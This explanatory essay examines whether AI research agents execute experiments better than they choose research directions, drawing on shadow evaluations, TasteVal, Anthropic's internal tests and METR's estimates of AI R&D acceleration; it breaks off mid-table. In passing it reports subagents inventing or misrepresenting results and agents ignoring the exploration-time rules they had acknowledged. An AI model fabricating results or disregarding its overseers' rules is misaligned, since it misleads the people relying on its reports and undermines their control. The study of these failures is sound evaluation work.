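# Do AI agents really execute research better than they choose it? The evidence for a gap and for a measurement artifact

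## Execution, choice of direction, and how each is measured

An AI research agent is a software system that reads papers, writes and runs code, examines the results and writes them up, largely without human help. Much of the interest in such agents concerns research on AI itself, because agents that could do this work unaided might speed up the development of their successors. Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running, and most studies so far suggest that agents are much worse at this than at running them. The dispute is over whether agents really differ in the two abilities or whether the gap comes from how people measure them.

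Execution here means writing code, running and debugging experiments, and reporting results to pursue a research goal that someone else has set. Direction choice means deciding what to work on. The judgement behind it is usually called research taste, the ability to tell which problems, approaches and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results.

Researchers distinguished between choosing a direction and executing it in their own work before agents could do much of that work. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers. One described a cycle of identifying the important problem, deciding what to do about it, and then doing the "raw execution work". All eight said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. Six stressed planning and forming hypotheses, though their accounts suggest that these take comparatively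 few hours. An agent could therefore do the work that fills most of a researcher's day and still leave the decisions that shape a project to a person.

### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. The software around it, called the scaffold, makes it an agent. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. In a long project, this loop may repeat thousands of times. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the scaffold eventually has to shorten or drop older history. The agent then depends on summaries and any notes it has kept.

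Scaffolds vary between studies. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models choose experiments, gave most models a minimal scaffold with a command line, web search, a page reader and a tool for waiting until an experiment finishes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose scaffold named OpenClaw. Its agents had a whole virtual machine, could hand work to subagents, kept a research log and could check their remaining money, compute and time at any moment. The same model makes a different agent in each scaffold and may score differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists this sensitivity to scaffold and task setup among the limits of research benchmarks because it makes results from different setups hard to compare. Evaluators use the term under-elicitation when a setup brings out less than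 the model can do.

### A small project from question to result

Jaffe and Sherburn published one example task, which they did not use in the benchmark. It concerns pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from a large body of documents. The researcher starts with about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, including spam, cookie notices and navigation menus as well as articles. The researcher must pick 500 million tokens and put them in order. A fixed program then trains a small model of about 33.5 million parameters on the selection. The score is the model's average error in predicting clean text it has not seen, with each language weighted equally. The researcher has 40 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU) for the whole project.

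The equal weighting makes the task hard because the pool holds about 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A researcher has to discard most of the Chinese text and decide how often to repeat the Zulu text.

When Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the task, they decided that selecting multilingual training data was a problem worth 40 GPU hours. That was a choice of direction, and it leaves researchers who attempt the task to choose only an approach. They could use an existing model to grade documents for quality, look for documents that resemble the clean target text, focus on the proportions of the nine languages, or work on the order of the training data.

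The next step is to choose an experiment. The first one in the published example is deliberately simple. It gives every language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, filters nothing, and repeats a language's text from the start when it runs out. Training would go through the Zulu text between four and five times and the Basque text about one and a half times. Nobody expects this selection to win, but it provides a baseline for judging whether later filtering or rebalancing helps.

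Execution starts when a coding agent takes the description. The agent writes the program that assembles the selection, launches the training run, logs the error during training, checks that the finished model loads, scores it and reports the result for each language. Repairing a crashed run also counts as execution. The benchmark's rules don't allow the coding agent to make research decisions, so if a description leaves out something important, the agent must send it back rather than guess.

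After reading the report, the researcher chooses direction again. Suppose the error on Zulu is far higher than on the other languages. Repeating the same few documents may have stopped helping, in which case the researcher should try a smaller Zulu share. Or the Zulu pool may be mostly menus and boilerplate, and should be cleaned first. Testing either explanation uses part of the 40 hours. Choosing well depends on interpreting the last result correctly, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn count interpretation as part of taste.

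### Problem, approach and next experiment

Direction choice happens at three levels: which problem to work on, which approach to take, and which experiment to run next. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a similar progression among its staff in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. New employees carry out tasks that others have specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

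Studies that seem to contradict each other often test different levels of choice. TasteVal gives the model a problem and tests how well it designs experiments and learns from them. Kirgis and colleagues also supplied the research question, but their agents had to find an approach, judge when it had failed and keep this up for six days. Anthropic took single moments from its researchers' work and compared the next step a model proposed with the one the researcher had taken. None of these studies tests whether an agent can find a problem worth solving, which is probably harder to test than choosing an experiment or an approach, because the worth of a problem can take years to show. A model might well match experts at picking the next experiment and still pick poor problems.

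When the judgement is made also matters. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot unsound research proposals, sorts related benchmarks by whether the judgement comes before, during or after execution. Ranking finished papers is useful, but those papers already contain their results, and research taste as used here means judging research without them.

### Three kinds of evaluation

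Tasks like the language-selection project are verifiable, meaning a program can score the result against a fixed measure. In MLE-bench, agents enter 75 Kaggle data-science competitions and a program compares their scores with the human leaderboards. In RE-Bench, agents and human experts work under time limits on seven research engineering problems. Kirgis and colleagues point out that such tests are objective, repeatable and cheap to run in large numbers, but the tests can cover only work whose success reduces to measures chosen in advance. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, warns of "streetlighting", which is extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

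Most verifiable tasks test execution, since the goal comes with the task, but they can also be designed to test the choice of direction. In TasteVal, a program does the scoring. The model under test only describes experiments and reads reports, and the same coding agent does the programming for every model and human expert. Differences in score should therefore reflect the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn express the outcome as a compute multiplier, which is the compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the agent needs to reach it. If the expert needs 20 GPU hours and the agent needs 10, the multiplier is 2.

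Another method is to submit agent-written papers to a conference or workshop, where reviewers assess them without knowing who wrote them. This allows open-ended work, and a few agent-written papers have passed review. But the verdicts are noisy. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

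The remaining option is to have people who know the question well grade the agent's answer at length. Kirgis and colleagues did this with what they call shadow evaluations, in which an agent receives the research question of an unpublished paper and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the agent's work. These researchers have spent months on the question, so they are likely to notice a superficial answer. Because the findings are not yet public, the design also avoids contamination, the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. However, the graders know that a machine wrote the paper they are grading, they may prefer the route they took themselves, and grading takes days from the few people qualified to do it. The first study covered two papers.

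Programs usually score how well an agent executes research, while people usually judge its choice of direction. A difference in results could therefore come from the agent's abilities or from how they are measured, and it is hard to tell which. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field, reports that systems can do well on measurable proxies while experts find their output shallow or incremental. This could happen because the agents lack judgement or because the proxies are too easy.

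### The reported pattern

Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals. A November 2026 update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found models weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On TasteVal, however, the best model beat the expert baseline at choosing experiments.

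### The true gap and the measured gap

A test score can misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few evaluate AI capabilities rigorously. A comparison of two abilities is affected by the errors of both tests, and notation helps to keep track of them.

Let E be an agent's standing relative to human experts in execution, and D its standing relative to them in direction choice. Standing could mean, for instance, the share of a stated group of experts whom the agent outperforms. The true gap is E − D. Now let e be the error in measuring E and d the error in measuring D, each counted as the measured value minus the true one. Then

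measured gap = (E + e) − (D + d) = (E − D) + (e − d).

The measured gap is too wide when a test scores the agent's execution too high (e above zero) or its choices too low (d below zero). If the two errors have the same size and sign, they cancel.

Contamination is the main suspected source of measurement error on the execution side. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that some benchmarks draw on public material such as GitHub, Kaggle and published papers, which could leak into training data and lead evaluators to overestimate what agents can do. Such leakage raises measured E and widens the measured gap.

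The other suspected errors lower measured D. One is a harsh human baseline. The baseline is the human performance that a study compares the agent with, including who the people were and what time, tools and money they had. TasteVal uses the best expert attempt on each task, and a shadow evaluation compares six days of an agent's work with a paper that took months. Whether this is an error depends on the question, since comparing agents with the best experts is fair if one wants to know how agents measure up to them. A poor scaffold can also lower measured D if it works well for running code but gives a model little room to plan or start over.

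Neglecting base rates, by contrast, is a mistake in interpreting the result. A base rate is the share of research ideas that succeed in a stated population. If most ideas from good human researchers also fail, a run of failed ideas from an agent is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks. Finally, an agent may lack long-horizon coherence, the capacity to keep track of goals, instructions, budgets and earlier findings over days or weeks. An agent that loses track of its deadline will make choices that look like poor taste.

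An error in one term of the formula can also affect the other. A bad scaffold hurts execution as well, so it changes the measured gap only by the difference between the two effects. Contamination can raise D, because an agent choosing between published ideas might remember which one succeeded. Jaffe and Sherburn list possible errors in both directions for their own benchmark. Their tasks give fast, clean feedback that frontier research seldom offers, which may make models look better at choosing experiments than they are. But a run by their best model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so a comparison at equal cost might favour the model more.

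The formula is true by definition, because it counts any difference between a measurement and the true value as error. It helps interpret the evidence but cannot show that any of these errors is large, or even present. It also assumes that E and D share a scale, which they currently do not. A reviewer's grade on a six-point scale, for example, cannot be subtracted from a compute multiplier. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find that results are "difficult to place on a common scale" even among technical benchmarks, where models do well on optimisation and badly on complex debugging. D may also differ for problems, approaches and next experiments, so an agent could have a wide gap at one level and none at another. It is therefore easier to tell the direction of most of the suspected errors than their size.

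## The case that agents execute well but choose directions badly

People who believe the gap is real often argue that a score lets an agent make up for bad guesses with many attempts. On a verifiable task, an agent can make a change, keep it if the score improves, and try again hundreds of times. It can therefore beat a skilled person without choosing especially well at any one step. Kirgis and colleagues call this hill-climbing and argue that it stops working when research has no score to improve. Someone still has to think of hypotheses worth testing, decide what evidence would settle the question, and notice when an approach has failed.

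This would explain why an agent might excel on research benchmarks and still do poor research. It also leads to the testable prediction that an agent given an open question and plenty of resources should manage the engineering but go wrong where only judgement can guide it. If open-ended projects were just too long or complicated for agents, one would expect crashed runs and broken code as well as bad choices. The same group had already seen an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, build and ship an iPhone app on its own in OpenClaw, the scaffold they later used for research.

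### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues based their shadow evaluations on one question from each of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but were not yet public. The first paper is by David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, and their coauthors. It is about the "personas" of language models, which are stable patterns in how a model behaves. The agent had to find out whether one can break a persona down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also had to test whether changing a trait affects some behaviour it had not trained for.

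The second question came from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his coauthors. It concerns TabPFN, a model for data in tables, which takes labelled examples alongside new rows and predicts the missing labels without further training. Its accuracy can drop without warning when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly, and that uses something particular to this type of model.

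The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising routes and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of credit for model calls, separate credit for GPUs, and access to the open web. The original deadline was 120 hours. Both agents submitted lists of what they would do with more time alongside drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject", so Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours. The team also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for more readable rewrites, but gave no advice specific to either question.

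The grades, on a conference review form, were low:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Africa called the Personas agent's experiments and methods "bizarre" and found the prose so hedged that it was often unclear what the agent had done. Nguyen objected to the main conclusion of the TabPFN paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work.

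The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, and typeset complete papers. When four of the TabPFN agent's rented GPU machines kept crashing, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The only technical obstacle that needed a person was the bug in OpenClaw. Subagents invented or misrepresented results in five cases, and the main agent caught each error before it reached the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make a paper look stronger. Both agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments contradicted them.

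Few people close to the project had expected this. Before sharing any results, the team surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. The collaborators were closer on the outcome, giving a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Seven of the twelve said creativity and judgement would be to blame if it did not, and only one chose execution.

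The engineering result is therefore hard to attribute to wishful thinking. However, execution also includes reporting results, which the agents did badly. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. They cited 16 and 36 works, while the original papers cited 52 and 69. Some of the lost marks reflect poor execution, and a strict accounting would count them against E, the agent's standing in execution, which would narrow the gap a little.

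### How good hypotheses became weak papers

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and interesting, and similar to the reviewers' own early approaches. The TabPFN agent, for example, began with signals that only this type of model provides, such as which labelled examples the model attends to when making a prediction. The similarity to the specialists' approaches suggests that the agents had some sense of direction.

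Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to identify five ways the projects went wrong. The agents misjudged what publishable research requires, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs, failed to back out of dead ends, used their resources poorly, and drifted from their instructions.

The failure to back out is clearest in how the agents used their time. The Personas agent budgeted 42 hours for open-ended exploration and planned to compare three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, dropped the other two without testing them, and ended its exploration after 5 hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and had rejected all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then changed its goal to arguing that the alarm it was supposed to build could not exist, and never went back to look for a seventh approach.

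Pilot runs had shown that agents commit too early, so the team barred each agent from starting to write its paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents still settled early. They could also have asked a new subagent, with no history of the failed attempts, to think again. They rarely did this, though they used subagents all the time for other work.

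The agents' quick rejections were a problem because their tests were poor. Good researchers also reject ideas quickly to save time, but the agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, which can easily miss a real effect. If a method works but the first test has so little data that it has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect, an agent that abandons the method after one negative result will discard a good idea 70% of the time. The agents also tended to test their most ambitious hypothesis first, so each hasty rejection moved them on to something safer. Africa noticed during the run that the remaining hypotheses were becoming narrower and less interesting.

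In the TabPFN run, the agent may have been right to reject the signals it tried. Nguyen wrote in his review that, in his experience, they do not work. But the agent wrongly treated a handful of failures as proof that nothing in the model's internals could help. A more careful researcher could have reported only that these signals failed and spent the remaining days on something else.

Each agent could get reviews of its draft from outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that human reviewers made later. In the TabPFN run, it objected that negative results on "six hand-designed statistics" did not establish the general claim, which is close to Nguyen's main criticism. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their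 claims. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The same model could thus point out a fatal flaw as a reviewer but did not act on it when running the project. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agent had trouble setting priorities. The human reviewers singled out the hand-picked data as damning, whereas the AI reviews listed it among many small complaints and the agent gave them all roughly equal weight. Agents may therefore judge research better than they conduct it, but the experiment can't establish this, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right. The agents' own reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

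The agents also let resources go unused, even though the logs show that they often checked how much money, computing and time remained. The Personas agent used little more than a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues think the models misjudge how much an agent can do in an hour, because they learned from text about people, who work far more slowly.

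The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run and later ignored them. Each could request one paid review from the strongest outside tool, but only one of the two did. These lapses may have more to do with memory over a long project than with taste.

### Where judgement failed

The evidence covers two of the three levels of direction choice, leaving out the choice of problem, which the agents did not make. Their initial approaches were about as good as the specialists'. They did much worse at choosing experiments that could really test an idea, and at deciding when to give up on an approach and look for another.

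If research taste means only judging ideas before any results are known, the good first hypotheses count in the agents' favour. The serious errors came after the first results, when an agent had to decide how much a negative result meant and what to do about it. TasteVal counts such interpretation as taste, and a working researcher probably would too, since almost every choice in a project follows from an earlier result. The first hypotheses may also be weaker evidence of taste than they appear, because an idea that specialists tried early on may be the obvious one to try, and an agent that has read the literature could arrive at it without much judgement.

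The case for a real gap is stronger for steering a project than for having ideas. Kirgis and colleagues describe the missing ability as creative problem solving, such as reframing the question or designing a stronger test of the same hypothesis, though the coauthors disagree about why it is missing.

### How much two papers can show

The study covers only two research questions. Counting two pilot runs and a check on the TabPFN question with another model and scaffold, the evidence comes from five runs. The check produced most of the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions typical of empirical papers at a top conference, and caution that agents might do better on incremental work that needs less creativity. They also don't know how much progress in frontier AI depends on open-ended questions rather than on improving known measures.

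Africa's review shows how the graders' attachment to their own approach could affect their reviews. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, he complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. The reviewers also coauthored the evaluation. A blind reviewer might have given the Personas paper a 3, for example, but seems less likely to have accepted it, because the faults the reviewers describe don't depend on a preferred method. Other experts can judge this for themselves in only one case, because the TabPFN paper was unpublished when the evaluation came out, and Kirgis and colleagues therefore withheld the agent's version and the detailed logs.

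Some members of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and their reading of the logs. The risk of bias is probably greatest for the five failure modes, since anyone who reads thousands of log entries expecting poor judgement will find examples. Figures such as 5 hours of exploration out of a planned 42 leave less room for interpretation. The team also recorded its collaborators' predictions in advance, included people with other views, and published the full reviews.

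The task may have pushed the agents towards weak papers, because they had to submit something and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. An agent that had run out of ideas could only write up its negative results or miss the deadline. This may explain why the TabPFN agent wrote a negative paper, but not why it stopped looking for alternatives with more than four days left.

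Six days is also much less than the months the original authors spent. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left money and time unused, and that the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments rather than the number. They expect more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults, and the 24-hour extension supports this somewhat. The Personas agent spent part of it on a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed decisively, and the TabPFN agent's final draft got another "Weak Reject" from its own reviewer. But one extra day is a weak test of what several weeks would do.

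Finally, the results cover only one generation of models. Pilot runs without the extra reasoning produced noticeably worse literature reviews and prose, but the main failures were the same. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it could do in frontier AI research. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

### What AI companies leave to people

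The companies that build the models see agents work on a far larger scale. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), a study of how well research agents judge their own proposals, cites METR's assessment of the risks from agents inside four frontier AI companies. METR found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions, though the companies report that agents write much of their code and support a growing number of experiments. Kanke observes that the step the companies have kept for people is close to what researchers call taste.

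To people who believe in the gap, METR's finding looks like confirmation from the best-informed users. The companies compete hard and quickly handed coding over to agents, so if agents chose research directions well, at least one company would probably be using them for that. But the finding describes what companies do, and they could have reasons for it other than the agents' ability.

Executives might want a person to answer for the research agenda, even if an agent would choose a slightly better one. A failed training run costs a known amount, but a bad agenda can waste a year and a large share of the company's computing. Delegating the agenda would also save little time if planning takes as few hours as Owen's interviews suggest.

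Companies may also lack the evidence to judge whether agents choose directions well. An engineer can check an agent's code in an afternoon, but finding out whether a research agenda was good may take months or years. A cautious manager will not rely on agents' choices until they have a record of good ones, and agents cannot easily build that record if nobody follows their choices. Safety is another possible reason to leave the choice to people, because an agent that sets the agenda for AI research influences its successors. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 show that a company may restrict a model's use in AI research for reasons other than inability. But those limits applied to a model that Anthropic offers to outsiders, so they don't show how it divides the work among its own staff and agents.

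Companies will almost certainly not let agents set research agendas if agents cannot do it, but for these other reasons they might also refuse agents that can. If h is the probability that they would refuse capable agents, then observing that no company delegates agendas multiplies the odds that agents are unable by about 1/h. The odds double if h is one half, but rise by only about a ninth if h is nine tenths, which makes the observation nearly worthless as evidence. Nobody has measured h, but it is probably high for whole research agendas. It should be lower for small choices such as the next experiment, where mistakes do little harm and a person can step in.

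METR's wording weakens the inference a little further, because some reliance could exist even though METR found no evidence of it. Agents might also influence an agenda without setting it, for example by drafting the options a person chooses from.

More direct evidence would come from asking an agent to choose and comparing its choice with a person's, whether or not anyone acts on the choice. Anthropic made this kind of comparison between Claude's next steps and those of its researchers. The shadow evaluations also offer some direct evidence about budgets. Their agents had money to allocate and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, even though they rated their own papers as rejects.

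### Faster progress with people in charge

If agents execute well, they should speed up research even while people choose its direction. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

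The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4 times. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

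The main published measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A faster rise in the index shows that the company is producing better models sooner, but not who chose the research that led to them. The index may also be a poor guide to work outside benchmarks. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its own index, on tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

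METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. These judgments also fit the claim that agents execute research better than they choose it, but a model could fall short of full automation for many reasons besides choosing directions badly.

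If the acceleration is large enough, it could even count against the view. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress requires speeding up researchers' labour by much more than a factor of two. Progress also comes from using more computing for training, so algorithmic progress would have to run perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing to test ideas. If these two inputs matter about equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about ten times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, and calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

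If people still do a share q of the original work at their old speed, research as a whole can go at most 1/q times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, q can be at most a tenth. Either choosing directions took at most a tenth of researchers' time before agents arrived, or agents must now be doing some of the choosing. Agents seem likely to be making at least the small decisions, because ten times as many experiments produce ten times as many results to interpret. People could still choose the problems and the main approaches.

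But the speed-up may be much smaller than ten. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI once this is counted. One version of the calculation uses the formula

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

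With computing fixed, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If research computing doubles too, twice the labour is enough. Researchers could work twice as fast even if they spent up to half of their original working time choosing directions without help from agents.

If agents have poor judgement, progress should eventually slow, because people would still have to choose what to work on and would become the bottleneck as everything else got faster. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight METR gave to the time people spend deciding what to work on.

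## The case that choosing directions is a skill agents are now acquiring

How long people remain a bottleneck depends on whether agents' judgement is improving. Some who accept that the gap is real expect it to close, because models have gained one ability after another and research taste may be a later one.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that humans have a large lead in choosing goals. But it also suggests that taste may be an ability that AI systems lack for a time and then gain, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny, working out what people believe, and solving linguistic riddles.

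The analogy is weak evidence by itself, because a list of abilities that models have gained leaves out the ones they still lack. Research taste may also be harder to learn than explaining jokes. The web is full of jokes, and most readers can tell at once whether an explanation of one is right. But papers rarely describe the ideas their authors rejected, and a researcher may wait months to learn whether a choice was good. Whether taste follows the same course probably depends on whether developers can find enough examples of good and bad choices to train on.

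Anthropic admits that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might never come from more data and computing. Progress would then need a new idea, such as a different model architecture. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because every ability it can measure, including vaguer ones like code quality, has so far improved along a similar curve. But nobody has a good measure of how well models pick problems, so nobody would notice if that ability weren't improving.

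The essay also argues that great taste may matter less than people suppose. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, work that agents already do well. If so, agents could drive much of AI progress with mediocre taste, which would make the gap less important but no smaller.

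If the gap is a temporary lag, each generation of models should choose better than the last, and the first gains should appear where feedback comes quickly. Some of Anthropic's internal figures fit this pattern. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer can't say in advance what a solution looks like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But another instance of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the engineers still chose the problems.

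Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. With a score to improve and that many hours, the agents may also have done better by trying more ideas rather than by choosing better ones.

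### A test on researchers' detours

To study individual choices, Anthropic went through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code, its coding agent, on open-ended questions such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. Various Claude models then read the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

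The judge preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026.

These figures do not show that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, because in all 129 cases the researcher had made a poor choice. Anthropic pointed this out and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

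A rough calculation combines the two results. Suppose a share s of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. The model would then have the better idea in a share

0.64s + 0.20(1 − s)

of all decisions, which is more than half only if s is above 0.68. Few researchers who go wrong two times out of three would keep their jobs. The calculation is a little unfair to the models, because a suggestion that merely equals a strong move does not count as better. Real decisions also include many that are neither detours nor strong moves. Even so, the researchers probably still chose better overall.

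The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage because every model faced the same moments. At 13 points, it is also fairly small for a sample of this size. Assuming the two models' results are independent, chance alone would produce a difference of 12 points or more about one time in twenty.

The judge is another weakness. It had the outcome of the researcher's choice, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so it was comparing a known failure with a predicted result. Hindsight can also make a sensible choice look foolish, such as checking the most likely cause of a crash first when the cause turns out to be something else. And a Claude judge might give newer Claude models higher scores because of how they write. The low score on strong moves shows that it did not favour Claude regardless of the facts, but a milder bias could still account for part of the rise.

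Anthropic calls the result an early signal, which seems about right. A better test would be to run the experiment the model proposes.

### How TasteVal tests the choice of experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal, released in October 2026, to do this. They call the model or expert under test the Researcher and the coding agent that carries out the experiments the Coder. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8.

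Two other models keep these roles separate. One screens the Researcher's descriptions, and the other rejects any report in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests next steps. The Coder is not told whether it is working for a model or a person.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, which they keep private so that no model can train on them. The tasks include selecting training data, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a GPU common in AI data centres, and must finish within 120 hours of real time. The Researcher can see its score on one set of data, but its final result comes from a second set it never sees. This limits what it can gain by fitting its solution to the quirks of the first set.

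For the baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and whose research related directly to their task. The experts were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature before they began. They then directed the same Coder under the same budgets, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model's result is its average over six attempts per task, so an average model run is compared with the best of about three experts.

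### Working out a compute multiplier

On the benchmark's scale, a deliberately simple solution scores 0 and the best expert's final result scores 1. In an example from Jaffe and Sherburn, the expert reaches 1 at the end of the 40 hours, while the model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. They compare the two runs at the lower of the final scores, which here is the expert's:

compute multiplier = expert's computing ÷ model's computing = 40 ÷ 20 = 2.

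Now suppose the model ends another task with a score of only 0.6, which the expert passed after 10 hours. The comparison is then at 0.6, which the model used its whole budget to reach, so the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average multipliers geometrically, so that needing half the computing on one task cancels needing double on another. The average over these two tasks is √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71, so the model would count as worse than the experts overall, even though it clearly beat them on the first task.

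The direct comparison with experts works poorly for models far from the experts' level. For instance, a model gets no credit for how far it exceeds the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0) is closest to it in release date, then convert the result into expert units.

### Models overtake the expert baseline

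The best of the 20 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A selection of the results shows how quickly models got there:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
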